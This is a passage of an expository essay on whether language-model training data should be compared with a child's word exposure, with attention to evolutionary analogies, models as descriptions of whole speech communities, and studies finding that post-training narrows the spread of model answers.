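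Chemla and Nefdt apply the argument to an experiment by Julie Kallini and colleagues, who trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions put the words in reverse or random order, which no human language does. Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn such impossible languages as easily as real ones, but the GPT-2 models did better with natural English. Chemla and Nefdt don't find this surprising, since GPT-2's design had already been selected over a long period for learning human languages.

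It is less clear how much such selection can build into a design. Engineers use a benchmark to see which design performs best, and the design is a fairly short program. Transformers also learned the rules of changing grids in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so selection has not made them specialists in language. Chemla and Nefdt reply to such arguments that a large network may contain separate parts for separate tasks. But those parts would have to form during training, so they would not be evidence that the design favours language from the start.

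Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, draws the line between learning and evolution in the same place. Adjusting weights within one training run counts as development. Selection acts on whole trained models, which developers copy, modify or abandon. This is evolution in the strict sense only if new models inherit much from old ones, models vary, and successful models are more likely to have successors. Dalla Riva thinks small experimental populations are more likely to meet these conditions than the commercial market.

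He also suggests that selection by developers could add to what models learn from next-word prediction. Whether a computer program works or a proof is valid may have only a faint effect on which word comes next, so prediction alone may teach a model little about it. But developers notice which models get such things right, and they build their next models on those.

### Whether training is itself a kind of evolution

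Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, go further and call the training run itself evolution. In their analogy, the random starting weights and later adjustments supply variation, the training text is the environment, and prediction error determines what survives. A trained model would then resemble a spider that can spin a web without having learned how. They conclude that a model's success is no evidence about whether children learn grammar or develop it the way they develop adult bodies.

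Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training takes an evolutionary amount of time, citing ChatGPT's answer that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text. That is about right for 500 billion tokens, read day and night at 250 words a minute. But OpenAI used only 300 billion, which would take about 1,700 years. Even 2,855 years is only about 114 human generations, and by their own account human language took tens to hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. They also treat each adjustment of the weights as a small generation and count billions of them. But a training program adjusts the weights once per batch of text, and GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens, so training adjusted its weights only about 100,000 times.

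The analogy doesn't fit their own definition of evolution either, which requires blind variation and selection in populations over generations. A training run normally has one network, not a population. The changes to its weights aren't blind, because backpropagation calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error.

Their essay also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the analogy. If training gives a model something like an innate grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from fairly little text, but struggle with an artificial one that breaks the rules all human languages share. Kallini and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because their models started from random weights.

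Chemla and Nefdt also discuss research suggesting that any resemblance to human grammar is limited. Researchers have found strings of words that are nonsense to any reader but get a model to name a country's capital more reliably than a plain English question does. Children who learn English don't also learn to respond to such strings.

The count depends heavily on how training is matched to human history. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, only later training counts as childhood, and 30 trillion tokens drop out of the comparison. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, those tokens all count, and the ratio for an average five-year-old remains 670,000. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023), in *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism*, call the choice an unanswered question and find the comparison weak either way. Human language is unlikely to have evolved to make people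 good at predicting the next word, and prediction is only part of how infants learn. Infants also extend a new word to other things of the same shape, whereas a model trained on text alone has no exposure to the things its words describe.

### Words heard along one line of descent

We can roughly quantify the lineage claim. If people have been talking for 100,000 years and a generation lasts 25 years, a single line of descent from mother to daughter has 4,000 generations. We also assume that each woman hears 200 million words, or about thirty years of listening at Frank's rate.

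4,000 generations × 2 × 10⁸ words = 8 × 10¹¹ words

| | Trillions of words |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020), 300 billion tokens | 0.2 |
| One line of descent over 100,000 years | 0.8 |
| Chinchilla (2022), 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.05 |
| A model with 30 trillion tokens | 22.5 |
| A population of 10,000 people over 100,000 years | 8,000 |

The total language input along the line of descent falls between the training sets of GPT-3 and Chinchilla in size, but more recent training sets are far larger. To match 30 trillion tokens, the line would have to go back 2.8 million years, to about the beginning of the genus *Homo*, when few researchers think anyone spoke in sentences.

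The result also depends on whether we count a single line of descent or the whole population, and neither choice is obviously right. Counting one woman in each generation gives only a twenty-eighth of the language in the model's training data. But selection acts on populations, so one could argue for counting everybody. With 10,000 people alive at a time, the total is more than 350 times the training data.

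Even an exact match would prove little, because genes don't store the words that ancestors heard. A woman who heard 200 million words passed on the same genes she would have passed on after hearing half as many. Her talent for language could affect later generations' genes only by changing how many surviving children she had. Under the limit on selection described earlier, a population of 10,000 could gain at most about a megabyte of information in 4,000 generations, or one bit for every 100,000 words in the sum. A model's training program, by contrast, uses every token to adjust the weights.

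Culture does pass on some of what ancestors learned. A child who learns to count gets, in a few dozen words, a number system that took people thousands of years to develop. But she receives this inheritance through speech and writing, which the usual count already includes, so adding her ancestors' words would count it twice. A model receives the same inheritance through its training text, so the inheritance gives the child an advantage only to the extent that languages have adapted to human learners in particular.

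### The language of a community

The claim that a language model represents a community does not depend on assumptions about prehistory. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model is a model of a variety of language. Linguists use "variety" for any kind of language defined by who produced it, in what situation and when. English is a variety, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women and the speech of a single person. Grieve and colleagues define a variety as a population of texts, including conversations. A model's training data is then a sample from that population, and often a poor one, because developers take whatever is easy to collect.

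This may explain part of the data gap. A broad variety of a language contains more variation than the narrower ones within it, so a model of all the English on the internet has more to learn than a model of one household's conversation. Grieve and colleagues argue that extra text helps mainly by adding diversity, and they expect developers to gain more from new varieties than from more text in the same ones. Feng and Frank's experiments support this on a small scale, since speech from more homes helped their models with mixed speech but did not clearly help with grammar. Much of a large model's training text may likewise serve to capture variation across the community rather than to teach the grammar its members share.

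In *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, Han (2026) argues against treating a language model as one more speaker of a language, because its output comes from text by a whole population and its later training changes how often it uses each word or construction. Han builds on work by the linguist Salikoko Mufwene, who describes how each speaker assembles a personal version of a language from the speech of the people she meets, which never covers the whole language variety.

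In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know and leaves out most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Comparing the number of words in a model's training data with the number a child encounters would then be like comparing a library's collection with what one reader has read.

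Farrell and colleagues also argue that making large models larger won't remove their fundamental difference from intelligent agents, which can build new models of a changing world and revise them. That argument has held up less well, because GPT-6 Astra needed about as many actions as people did on the levels it completed in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But the community claim doesn't depend on this argument, since a system can act and explore and still have learned its language from many people.

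If a language model is treated as a model of a community, its training text can be divided among the members. Thirty trillion tokens is as much language as 56,000 well-read people encounter, in total, by age twenty, and none of them knows all the chemistry, case law and foreign languages that a chatbot does. Dividing the text is a reasonable correction for knowledge that people split among themselves, though a rough one because many of the 56,000 would have read the same things. It doesn't work for grammar, because each person learned the grammar of their language separately, from their own share of the words.

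### The spread of answers, or only the average

If a model describes a community, its answers to a question should vary about as much as the community's do. A model that always gave the most common answer would show what is typical but leave out everyone who would answer differently.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences to test models that had only been pretrained. At least 100 people had typed the next word for each sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top predictions of the largest model, which had 2.8 billion weights, included "swarm", "bee" and "colony".

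Across all the sentences, that model's probability for a word correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who gave that word. The model spread its guesses too widely. When three quarters of the people gave the same word, the model typically gave it a probability of about a quarter. Larger models matched people better than smaller ones. Some mismatch would be expected anyway, because the models learned from what people write, and people in an experiment may finish a sentence differently from someone writing an article.

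Chatbots usually have the opposite fault. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer, which is called post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the effect with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The models received a short description of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer. Ziaei used six questions and twelve countries, and divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

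| Version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model | Spread, relative to people | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.22 | 50.3 |
| After training on instructions | 0.59 | 51.2 |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6 |
| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9 |

Training on instructions halved the spread and hardly improved accuracy. Training on survey answers improved accuracy but narrowed the spread further, and unevenly across countries. For Nigeria, the predictions had only 11 per cent of the real spread, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for the rich Western countries. Making the model choose its answers more randomly had almost no effect. None of the first four versions did as well as choosing the most common answer to each question, which is right 52.6 per cent of the time.

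The table shows each model's single most probable answer for each respondent, and such predictions should vary less than people do. A forecaster who knows only that two women are 68, Australian and Catholic would make the same best guess for both, even if the women would disagree. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, another study from 2026, found that an ordinary statistical method, the random forest, narrowed the answers about as much as language models did. The random forest scored 0.72 on the study's measure of variation, and the language models scored between 0.67 and 0.85. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from the task. But the task was the same before and after the Llama model was trained on instructions, so it can't explain why the spread halved.

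Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a more direct test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured what share of a model's answers would have to change to match a target distribution. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released every training stage, the share was 24 per cent after pretraining and rose at each later stage, to 44 per cent. The pretrained models in the study were also unreliable, and all failed on targets with five options.

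Several other studies trace the loss of variety to post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger pretrained models produced more varied text than smaller ones, and variety fell only after post-training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that pretrained models continued the same passage in more varied ways than their instruction-trained versions, both in wording and in meaning. More varied text is not necessarily more humanlike, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people directly and found that the pretrained version almost always fitted human behaviour better than its post-trained counterpart. Across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the pretrained versions have become more like people, while the gap between them and the instruction-trained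 versions has grown.

Finished chatbots can still be good at predicting how groups differ. *Beyond Averages* (2026) repeated a shopping survey and found that several models closely matched people on which combinations of brand and special offer were more attractive, with correlations above 0.85. But the models' answers varied far less than people's. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers and found that even the best had limited ability to reproduce a group's responses, though larger models did better.

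People differ from one another in consistent ways, so a model of a population must reproduce those differences as well as the right amount of variation. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested for this using data from an experiment in which people had twice chosen a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". One person's two choices were usually more alike than two different people's choices. The researchers simulated 150 people with each of several models, and none of the models showed as large a difference between individuals as the human data did. Training on preferences generally reduced this difference further.

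The team tried to create individuals by including an invented person's age, job and home town in the prompt. Unrelated or scrambled sentences produced more diversity than these descriptions did, which suggests that much of the variation was noise. In another test, people disagreed more about which politicians are similar than about which animals are, but the simulated people mostly did not show this difference. All the models had 7 billion weights, so today's much larger ones may do better.

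A pretrained model is therefore a rough description of a community, and a finished chatbot is usually a worse description. This matters for the data gap because nearly all the text is used in pretraining, while the abilities that people compare with a child's or an adult's are mostly those of the finished chatbot.

### What one child can learn

If we treat a model as a population, the word count is no longer unfair, but we are also no longer comparing two learners. A model of a community's language can show that the language as a whole contains the patterns of a grammar, but not that a child could find them in the small part she hears. If the giant models represent populations, Piantadosi can't use them as evidence that a child needs no innate grammar, and nobody can use the size of their training sets as evidence that a child learns efficiently. The engineer's question also remains, because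 each member of the community became fluent after hearing a few tens of millions of words.

Small models trained on controlled amounts of text can still stand in for a single child. The 2023 paper *Large Language Models* defends them, as Warstadt and Bowman do, as a way to prove that something is learnable. But Chemla and Nefdt's argument also applies to these models. The BabyLM organisers rank entries partly by their BLiMP scores, and later entrants can build on the winning designs. A high score may therefore result partly from several rounds of selection as well as from the 100 million words of training text. Testing the winners on constructions not used to choose them would reduce this problem.

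Researchers can still learn from a success, although selection limits what it proves. If a winning design learned to form English questions from 30 million words, researchers would know that its biases and those words were enough. Unlike with a child, they could then change the design piece by piece to find out which biases it needed and whether those biases were specific to language.

Researchers can also build a population by training a separate model for each child. Feng and Frank did this for 16 children, but the models learned too little grammar to be compared on it. With many more hours of data from each home, the same method could show whether learners who hear different sentences arrive at the same grammar, as children in one community largely do.
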